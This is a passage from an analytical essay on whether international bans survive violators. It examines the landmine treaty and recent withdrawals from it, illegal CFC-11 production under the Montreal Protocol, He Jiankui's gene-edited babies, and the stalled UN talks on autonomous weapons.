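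Enforcement of the landmine treaty is weak even among members. Each member reports on its own stocks, and the treaty has no permanent inspectors. After mines injured Thai soldiers near the Cambodian border in July 2025, Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to get an explanation from Cambodia, which is also a member. Cambodia denied laying the mines. Greece and Ukraine have been in violation for more than fifteen years because they never finished destroying their stocks.

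The main record of how the treaty is doing comes from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which helped win the ban, and its sister coalition against cluster bombs. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025) lists 12 countries as producers, down from more than 50 that have made antipersonnel mines at some time. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively making or developing them. The report also says that Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had stopped production even though they never joined the treaty.

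Trade fell further than production. For 25 years after it began in 1999, the Monitor did not conclusively document any transfer of antipersonnel mines between states. Then in late 2024 the United States sent two shipments to Ukraine, which belongs to the treaty and had asked for the mines.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. ICBL-CMC estimated nonmembers' combined stocks at about 160 million in 1999 and puts them at less than 50 million now. But the 1999 figure included an estimate of 110 million for China, which told ICBL-CMC researchers in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. That correction could account for nearly the whole decline, and it is unclear how China counted its mines.

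### What the casualty figures measure

Researchers counted about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. Record-keeping improved over those years, so the real decline was probably larger. The numbers then rose. The table gives ICBL-CMC's figures for 2020 to 2024.

| Year | All recorded casualties | From factory-made antipersonnel mines | From improvised mines |
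|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,093 | 439 | 2,126 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 414 | 1,741 |
| 2022 | 4,709 | 628 | 1,517 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 833 | 2,071 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 1,540 | 2,077 |

The latest edition, published on November 24, 2026, counts 6,929 casualties in 2025. About 84 percent were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), which never joined the treaty, accounted for half the total. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) lists Afghanistan next, with 497, and Ukraine with 275.

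Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the high total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That fits Myanmar, whose army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began and whose opponents lay them too. But it does not explain most of the latest increase. The world's total rose by 650 between 2024 and 2025, and Syria's alone rose by 587, mainly because people were returning after Assad's fall to land that already had explosives in it.

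The casualty total is a poor measure of the treaty for other reasons too. Almost a quarter of the casualties in 2024 came from unexploded shells and similar debris, which the treaty doesn't cover. Another third came from improvised mines, mostly laid by armed groups. Casualties from factory-made mines are closer to what governments control, and they more than tripled in four years. The treaty's defenders can take little comfort from that increase, except that the users named most often, Russia and Myanmar, have not joined the treaty.

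The ban's benefit is easiest to see in mine clearance, because clearance doesn't depend on what Russia or Myanmar does. Global Rift reports that 32 members have now cleared every minefield they knew of. In March 2026, Croatia declared that it had finished, about thirty years after its war ended. Deminers worldwide cleared 163 square kilometers and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Ukraine's authorities suspect explosives across about 132,000 square kilometers. Much of that land will turn out to be safe, since surveys usually rule out far more ground than deminers have to dig up, but one large war can contaminate land faster than the world's deminers can clear it.

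### The countries that left

On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice." Finland followed two weeks later. Its president, Alexander Stubb, pointed out that Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines ruthlessly.

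| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Newdick's *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (2026) reports that Finland moved to restart production in October 2026 and plans to make a million mines. Finland had destroyed about a million a decade earlier to comply with the treaty.

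The landmine treaty does not let a country leave in the middle of a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended, which the law does not allow either. Its foreign ministry has said that Russia's mass use of mines gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor." Its lawmakers also argued that Ukraine had joined the treaty relying on the assurances it received when it gave up its nuclear weapons, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. ICBL-CMC answers that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and that its drafters meant it to apply in wars, including those started by another country. That is the better reading of the text, but it offers little comfort to Ukraine, whose 2023 counteroffensive got stuck in Russian minefields.

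Stubb's point about Russia is Merkle's argument applied to a real border, and it is weaker than it first appears. An Estonian mine is useful because Russian infantry might walk over it, whether or not Russia has mines of its own. If Russia had joined the treaty and obeyed it, Estonia would have had nearly the same reason to want mines. The five governments' actual objection is to giving up a cheap defensive weapon while living next to a large army. This is the second of Merkle's claims, and it would hold even if the ban on mines were universal.

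### How the treaty's defenders reply

Defenders of the landmine ban get their best evidence from armies. In January 2024 Latvia's military advised against withdrawing from the ban. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said mines did little against armored troops, guarding minefields took a lot of people, and newer weapons could do as much or more. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not currently need to withdraw in order to defend itself. Finland's forces said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. All three governments had decided to leave within months of the Estonian assessment.

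When the United States sent mines to Ukraine in November 2024, its defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russia had begun leading its attacks with soldiers on foot instead of armored vehicles. Mines work well against soldiers on foot, so Kalniņš's first objection was now weaker. His other two were as strong as before, and drones have made alternatives to mines easier to find. It's hard for an outsider to say who is right, and the Finnish government's own review of the question remains secret.

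Other replies concern civilians. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejected the idea that any mine can be safe. Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026), written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, similarly warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections. A careful army can fence and map its minefields, which Myanmar's does not do. But mines that Finland lays to stop an invasion would lie mostly in Finnish soil, and Croatia's thirty years of clearance suggest that removing them could take decades, even in a peaceful and fairly rich country.

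UN Secretary-General António Guterres worried about the example set by the five withdrawals, which he said risked weakening rules that had "saved countless lives." So far the damage has not spread far beyond Russia's neighbors. If it does, the harm will again grow with each withdrawal, but the five so far have not undone the mine clearance in Mozambique.

### Can a ban restrain countries that never joined?

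Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with the drop in production and the near end of the trade. Some of that restraint came from countries the treaty does not bind. At least nine of them, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia, have at some point adopted a formal halt to exports. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argued that the treaty changed American behavior too. The only known American use of antipersonnel mines between 1991 and the shipments to Ukraine was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

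A skeptic can explain most of this without appealing to a norm. Armies with precise missiles and good sensors may have lost interest in mines. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty opened for signature. Exporters also lost their customers, since a country that has promised not to own mines won't buy any. That last effect is a benefit of the treaty, but it comes from reduced demand rather than shame.

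Comparing antipersonnel mines with antivehicle mines, which the treaty permits, could help separate the two explanations. If nonmembers stopped making antipersonnel mines but kept making antivehicle mines, a general loss of interest in mines could not explain the change. Russia has kept developing both. Records of private discussions would help more, especially if they showed generals asking for mines and ministers refusing because of how it would look.

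Public denials are also informative, because governments don't bother to deny things that do them no harm. Iran, a nonmember, has claimed that it stopped exporting mines in 1997, yet its defense ministry was advertising two types for sale in 2025. Together, the claim and the advertisement suggest that Iran saw some value in appearing to comply, but not much. Votes at the UN are weaker evidence because a government gives up nothing by casting one. In December 2024 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty with 173 votes in favor, 14 abstentions and only Russia against. Finland, Poland and the Baltic countries had all reliably supported that resolution.

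The hardest test of a norm against landmines is a war in which they would be useful, and there the record is poor. Whatever restrained Russia, Myanmar and the United States in peacetime gave way when they had a strong military reason to use or supply mines. Russia and Myanmar have used them freely. The United States openly ended its halt to exports when an ally was losing ground, though it would not say how many mines it sent or of what type.

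However, the treaty may have caused part of the fall in demand that skeptics cite against it. Kalniņš said that Latvia had spent years deliberately developing alternatives to mines, and Finland's forces said they had adapted to the restrictions. An army that can't have mines learns to do without them, and after twenty years its officers may sincerely say they don't need any. The five countries that left the treaty stayed in for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which is longer than one would expect if it had only reflected what their armies already wanted.

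## What happened when civilian bans were broken?

Finland and its neighbors left the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion. Bans on industrial chemicals and medical procedures rarely involve that fear, so they show the effect of a violation when national security isn't at stake. In the 2010s, factories in China broke one such ban by making an ozone-destroying gas that every country had agreed to stop producing, and a scientist in Shenzhen broke another by creating the first babies with edited genes. The gas does cumulative harm, so a violation matters only in proportion to the amount released, whereas the scientist had to succeed only once to do exactly what the rules forbade.

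### The treaty that every country joined

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people, animals and crops from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phasing out these gases. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions. The protocol is one of the rare treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

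Governments had practical reasons to comply. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost suppliers and customers. Rich members have also paid for poorer ones to convert their factories. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far, which leaves a remainder 50 times Merkle's .01 percent.

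### How chemists found the leak

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, but old foam in walls and refrigerators still leaks the gas. Some emissions were therefore normal, but they should have fallen each year as the old foam ran out.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at remote stations around the world. Its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) inferred from this slowdown that global emissions had increased (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*).

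CFC-11 emissions can be estimated by comparing how fast natural processes destroy the gas with how fast the total in the atmosphere falls. In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held a little over 5 million metric tons of CFC-11. Natural processes destroy about one part in 57 each year, or roughly 92,000 tons, but the total was falling by only about 23,000 tons a year, so emissions were around 69,000 tons a year. Using a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated 67,000 tons a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 in the decade before 2012, an increase of 13,000 tons, give or take 5,000.

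A change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline, and the researchers estimated that it might explain as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the gap between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by 50 percent, and their simulations reproduced this only when emissions rose. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to start leaking about twice as fast. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

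### Tracing it to eastern China

Remote stations can measure the world's total well, but they are poor at locating a factory. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used two stations much closer to the suspected source, on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. These stations sample the air many times a day, so they detect pollution plumes as they pass. The team ran weather models backward to find where each plume had come from. In May 2019 they reported that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because many regions have no station near enough.

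The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* points to earlier reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The group's investigators had asked the companies, and more than 85 percent of those surveyed admitted using the gas, which was cheap and made good foam.

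The Chinese government inspected factories, closed some illegal plants and began testing finished products for CFC-11. Emissions then fell quickly. The table combines worldwide estimates from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) with estimates for eastern China based on measurements from the Korean and Japanese stations.

| Period | World, tons a year | Eastern China, tons a year |
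|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,000 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China to 2017) | 69,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

It is hard to say how much of the fall the exposure caused. Chinese inspectors found far too little illegal production to account for the emissions. Two other gases associated with making CFC-11 had begun to decline in eastern China a year or two before CFC-11 did, so some producers may have stopped before the news broke in May 2018. Still, the timing fits a crackdown better than any other explanation. The pandemic could not have caused the fall because it began afterward.

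### What the breach cost

Much of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak for decades, so the damage depends on how much the factories made, not just on how much has escaped so far. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tons a year between 2013 and 2018. Global emissions peaked at about 350,000 tons a year in the late 1980s. Unreported production was therefore 7 to 29 percent of peak emissions, which would be a disastrous failure rate by Merkle's standard.

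The illegal CFC-11 production did little lasting damage. If the decline in emissions continues, the illegal gas will add less than 2.5 percent to the atmosphere's chlorine. In *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) expected the hole to largely disappear by 2065 if everyone complied. They found that ten years of illegal production for foam would delay this by a few years, and that emissions that stayed at 67,000 tons a year would delay it by well over a decade. The production seems to have ended sooner than in either scenario, and the Ozone Secretariat predicts only a small delay.

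Emissions that the treaty permits may delay the ozone layer's recovery more than the cheating did. Companies can still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators allowed this because they assumed only 0.5 percent would escape. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), eliminating these emissions could return chlorine over the middle latitudes to its 1980 level almost four years sooner.

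The monitoring also has gaps, and it can provide excellent evidence that someone is emitting a gas without showing who. The same assessment could not establish whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had stopped. It also found that global emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers, were about 17,200 tons in 2019, while official reports implied 2,200. The treaty's members discussed this discrepancy again in November 2026 and asked for more analysis, but they could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

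### The rules on editing embryos in 2018

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became practical after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Critics worry about unintended mutations, about children who cannot consent, and about parents buying advantages for their offspring.

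No worldwide treaty forbids using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention forbids it, but binds only the 29 or so European countries that have ratified it. Most other restrictions are national. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications to do it.

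China's health ministry had told fertility clinics in 2003 not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but no criminal law specifically covered gene-edited babies. Scientists' guidance was also mixed. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to create such babies until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, and some critics later thought this had encouraged the man who broke the rules.

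Research on embryos that nobody would implant remained legal in several countries, including China, Britain and the United States, so careful laboratories could still investigate whether editing was safe. Freitas and Merkle had wanted much the same arrangement for nanotechnology.

### How He Jiankui got past them

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford. He wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter human cells. Some people inherit a broken version and resist most strains of the virus. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not.

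There was little medical reason for the editing. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, and the children could avoid the virus later in the ways other people do. The editing was also poor. He Jiankui did not reproduce the natural mutation in either of his first pair of twins, and one of them kept a normal copy of the gene, so she is probably not resistant to HIV.

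Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money and organized the team privately to avoid supervision. Somebody forged the ethics approval. Chinese rules kept people with HIV out of fertility treatment, so other men took the fathers' blood tests. Eight couples signed up, and one withdrew.

He Jiankui did not need to hide much from colleagues to get past the rules. The Associated Press later reported that he had told several American scientists about his plans or about the pregnancy. One of them, the Nobel Prize winner Craig Mello, replied that he disapproved. None of them went public, although Joy's relinquishment would have depended on scientists doing so.

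He Jiankui exposed his own work. His team registered the project in a public database of clinical trials in November 2018, after the twins' birth. Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, found the entry and published the story on November 25, days before a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He Jiankui had already prepared YouTube videos and given interviews to the Associated Press. He expected fame and perhaps admiration, but scientists around the world condemned the work. *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* (Zhang, 2019) describes an immediate official investigation.

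On December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). He and two colleagues, who received lighter sentences, were convicted of practicing medicine illegally. By then a second woman had given birth, bringing the number of edited children to three, according to JURIST's *Chinese gene-editing scientists convicted of illegal medical practice* (2019). The court found that the three men had broken the rules "in seeking fame and wealth," as quoted in The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*. In 2021, China made implanting an edited human embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

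### Did anyone follow him?

Merkle's prediction fits He rather well. Hundreds of laboratories could have edited an embryo, and nearly all held back. The one that went ahead was careless about safety and dishonest about consent. The case is also a good example of the unilateralist's curse, since He seems to have sincerely believed that he was helping people and that the world would come to accept what he had done.

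But the restrictions did not collapse. Seven years after He Jiankui's announcement, nobody else was known to have produced an edited baby, although thousands of clinics can implant embryos and CRISPR is cheap. A fertility clinic in Dubai had asked He for training, and Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in June 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Rebrikov said he would seek permission, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead.

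The law explains only part of this. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one, so few need editing. Legal research also found serious problems. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University found that cutting an embryo's DNA often made it lose much or all of a chromosome. A doctor who read that paper would have good reason to wait even in a country with no rules. Scientists learned this without starting a pregnancy, which undercuts the idea that restraint leaves everyone ignorant.

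### The companies that want to try again

By 2025 several investors and scientists thought the wait for heritable gene editing had been long enough. In January, Peter Visscher and colleagues published calculations in *Nature* suggesting that editing a handful of genes at once could one day sharply reduce a person's risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's and heart disease. Other geneticists objected that nobody knows enough about what those genes do together. In May, three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

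Several companies were moving the other way. Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur, founded Manhattan Genomics, first called the Manhattan Project, to correct mutations that cause disease. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, was also interested in enhancing healthy children. The best funded, Preventive, announced in October that it had raised nearly $30 million. Its chief executive, Lucas Harrington, said it would study whether editing could be made safe and would not rush into a pregnancy. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules might be less strict.

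These companies are a more serious test of the restrictions than He Jiankui was. He had to lie to a hospital and could not repeat his experiment once he was caught. A company with permission from one small country could treat patients openly, improve its methods and attract customers from abroad. The unregulated remainder would then be a country where editing is legal, and other countries would have to decide what to do about parents who came home with an edited child.

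On the other hand, the companies still talk about doing safety research and getting permission, and a business that hopes to sell to ordinary parents has much to lose from a sick baby. If the first open trial follows years of such research, it will probably be safer than He Jiankui's. The restrictions will then have caused a useful delay, even if they eventually fail.

### How far the comparison with weapons goes

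CFC-11 provides the most encouraging evidence on detection. China's reports did not show the new production, but chemists in other countries found it. Some weapons work also releases substances that can give it away. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, revealing a test that the Soviet Union had not announced. Separating plutonium releases krypton-85, a gas that sensitive instruments can detect downwind. But a sealed vat of anthrax or a warehouse full of mines normally releases nothing.

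Detection was also slow. CFC-11 emissions rose in 2013, the first paper came out in 2018, and it took another year to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Six years of violations did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a government that diverted plutonium might need only weeks to make a bomb.

The response was easy by the standards of arms control, because China's government had no reason to protect foam factories that saved a little money and embarrassed the country. The Soviet government, by contrast, ran its germ weapons program itself and resisted pressure to close it. The CFC-11 case shows that a ban can recover from a large violation when the government of the country where it happens wants to stop it, but it offers little guidance for cases where that government is the violator.

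He Jiankui's case is better evidence about small groups. It supports Merkle's belief that somebody will try, even when nearly every expert objects and the work could end in prison. If he had been building something that could kill millions after one release, neither everyone else's restraint nor his punishment would have protected people from it. He was also unusually easy to catch because he wanted credit. A weapons program can stay hidden until its owner chooses to reveal it, and a state could give a similar scientist more money, better colleagues and protection from the police.

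The biggest difference is in how rivals react. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan tested its own 17 days later. No government responded to the birth of He's twins by trying to produce edited babies, since three children in China threatened nobody. If editing ever produced people with a clear advantage in, say, intelligence, governments might worry about falling behind, although the first of those children would take about twenty years to grow up.

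## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons be pointless if some armies ignored it?

Armies watch each other's drones closely and copy what works, whereas no government felt threatened by three gene-edited children. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has switched it on. A drone that circles over a field and attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank is autonomous in this sense, but a cruise missile that flies a thousand miles to a building chosen by an officer is not.

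Some autonomous weapons are old. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Both are used against machines, usually far from civilians, and for decades hardly anyone proposed banning them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, when weapons that could hunt people began to look feasible.

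### What armies already use

Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), but with many AI-assisted weapons a person still picks the target. With one type of drone common in Ukraine, the operator locks on to a vehicle and software then steers the drone the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The drone would not need much more software to choose the vehicle too.

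Some weapons makers have apparently already built drones that can choose and attack targets on their own. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that they had done so. A Ukrainian company said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of autonomous attacks on Russian vehicles. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that finds and selects its own targets using a small Nvidia computer sold for civilian robots. Even activists say such drones have appeared only in select instances so far, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is therefore still a little time for preventive limits of the kind Altmann wanted.

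### Who says a ban would disarm the scrupulous?

In July 2015 AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In reply, the journalist Evan Ackerman made Merkle's first claim in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, arguing that no letter, UN declaration or treaty would stop people from building armed robots because the technology was too cheap and too useful.

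Others have made versions of his second argument. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would be unworkable and could lead to more civilian deaths, since automation might make attacks more precise. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, opposed a global ban partly because it expected that Russia and China would not keep any promise they made.

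In the UN talks, governments have mostly given reasons against a treaty that don't depend on whether some armies would ignore it. At the latest conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia contended that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The open letter contains an answer to Ackerman. It argues that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once the big armies mass-produce them, they will reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. Joy had made the same point about germ weapons. This answer has weakened since 2015, because the V2U's civilian computer suggests that a builder can buy much of what such a weapon needs in ordinary shops.

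Making drones in large numbers still takes factories, and armies need large numbers because each drone usually destroys one target. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024. If a ban stopped 99.99 percent of production in an industry that size, about 200 drones a year would still be made. They could kill many people in a crowd, but an army fighting a war like Ukraine's would use them up within hours.

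### The remainder in Geneva

The unregulated remainder would be far larger than 0.01 percent. The campaign group Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By SIPRI's figures, those four countries accounted for about 47 percent of the world's military spending in 2024.

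The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols for particular weapons, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument," a word that left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair developed a text over three years. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 agreed a year later.

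The experts adopted their report in early September 2026 after heavy cuts. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of several safeguards on the last day. One was a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The deleted passages also required weapons to work predictably and reliably, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Xinhua summary of the same investigation. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

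谭 notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contained provisions much like the ones American diplomats deleted. The United States had thus accepted similar limits while no treaty bound Russia to them. An international rule that matched the directive would have required little change from the American military and might have restrained other countries. But this argument may not hold for long, because President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June, and the government had not published the new version by late September.

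In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The text included an agreed description of the weapons, though EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asked whether the experts had reached consensus without agreement.

The decision fell to a review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International and wants a treaty, describes the final morning in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two o'clock, the draft still called for members to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions."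 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and members will then decide whether to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while conceding that it might fall short. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

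Løvold concludes that willing states should negotiate through a separate process, as they did for landmines. Campaigners were already considering this when the previous review conference failed in 2021, according to Amnesty International UK. A separate process would free the majority from the Russian and American vetoes, but it would probably help its supporters less than the landmine process did. The mine ban took customers away from exporters that had not joined, but the United States, Russia, India and Israel can build autonomous weapons for their own armies and need no foreign buyers.

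### What made earlier limits work?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examined attempts to limit weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. The study covers failures and successes, and unspoken restraint as well as treaties. Scharre and Lamberth counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used.

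They built on lists of conditions by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, and sorted them into two groups. The first group affects whether states want a limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but they are also far more useful, so states have largely given up gas and kept nuclear weapons. The second group affects whether a limit can last. The limit must be clear, armies must be able to obey it in practice, and rivals must have some way to see whether they do. It also helps if only a few countries need to agree.

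The blinding-laser ban met most of these conditions. The rule is simple, and armies give up little by following it, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Rules for submarines failed because they were hard to follow. A 1936 agreement required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship, but a submarine has no room for them and is in danger on the surface. The United States abandoned the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

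These conditions are informed judgments more than tested laws, because they come from the same history that is used as evidence for them. "Military value" is especially hard to assess, because after a ban has held, it is easy to decide that the weapon was never much use.

Military AI as a whole is a poor candidate for arms control. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. The technology is mostly civilian, widely available and has no clear boundary, and many countries would have to cooperate. Its military value is also uncertain, which makes generals reluctant to give it up. But states restricted exploding bullets and poison gas without restricting chemistry, so they may be able to restrict particular uses of AI.

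They found that even the most successful agreements have had violators, and that partly successful ones can still reduce civilian deaths and soldiers' suffering. This bears directly on Merkle's argument.

Scharre and Lamberth also argue that armies in wartime hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind, and that a limit's legal status makes little or no difference. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 ban on poison gas but declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow the same reservation, so no member would have to observe its limits against an enemy that broke them.

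This would work better for drones than for most weapons, since some drones need only different software to attack without human approval. A victim that had kept the software ready could respond within weeks. The cheat could switch its drones over just as fast, but a few weeks' lead in drone software is much less dangerous than a few weeks' lead in nuclear bombs.

### Checking what the software does

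The same ease of switching makes inspection very hard. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted lookalike by measuring neutrons, but they find no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a neural network, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

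Even if inspection methods improved, a drone's owner could load a different program the day after an inspector confirmed that it waits for a human's approval.

It is easier to check whether an army has used autonomous weapons than whether it has them. Defenders can take apart crashed drones and sometimes learn what the software could do. Ukraine has published the components of many captured Russian weapons, including the V2U drone. This evidence comes too late for the first victims and may not show whether a person approved a particular attack. But autonomous drones are most useful in large numbers, and an army that used thousands would leave a lot of wreckage to examine.

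Fujimoto and Benz doubt that the time is right for formal limits, because countries are still working out what they want from military AI and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information, which reduce the risk of war without limiting anyone's weapons. They also want AI researchers to develop the missing inspection tools. That is sensible, but Coe and Vaynman's problem will remain, because a government that let rivals examine its targeting software closely enough to trust it might also show them how to fool it.

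### A full ban or narrower rules?

Proposals for regulating military AI range from banning all autonomous weapons to keeping machines out of one decision. If a minority of armies ignored the rules, they would undermine some of these proposals much more than others.

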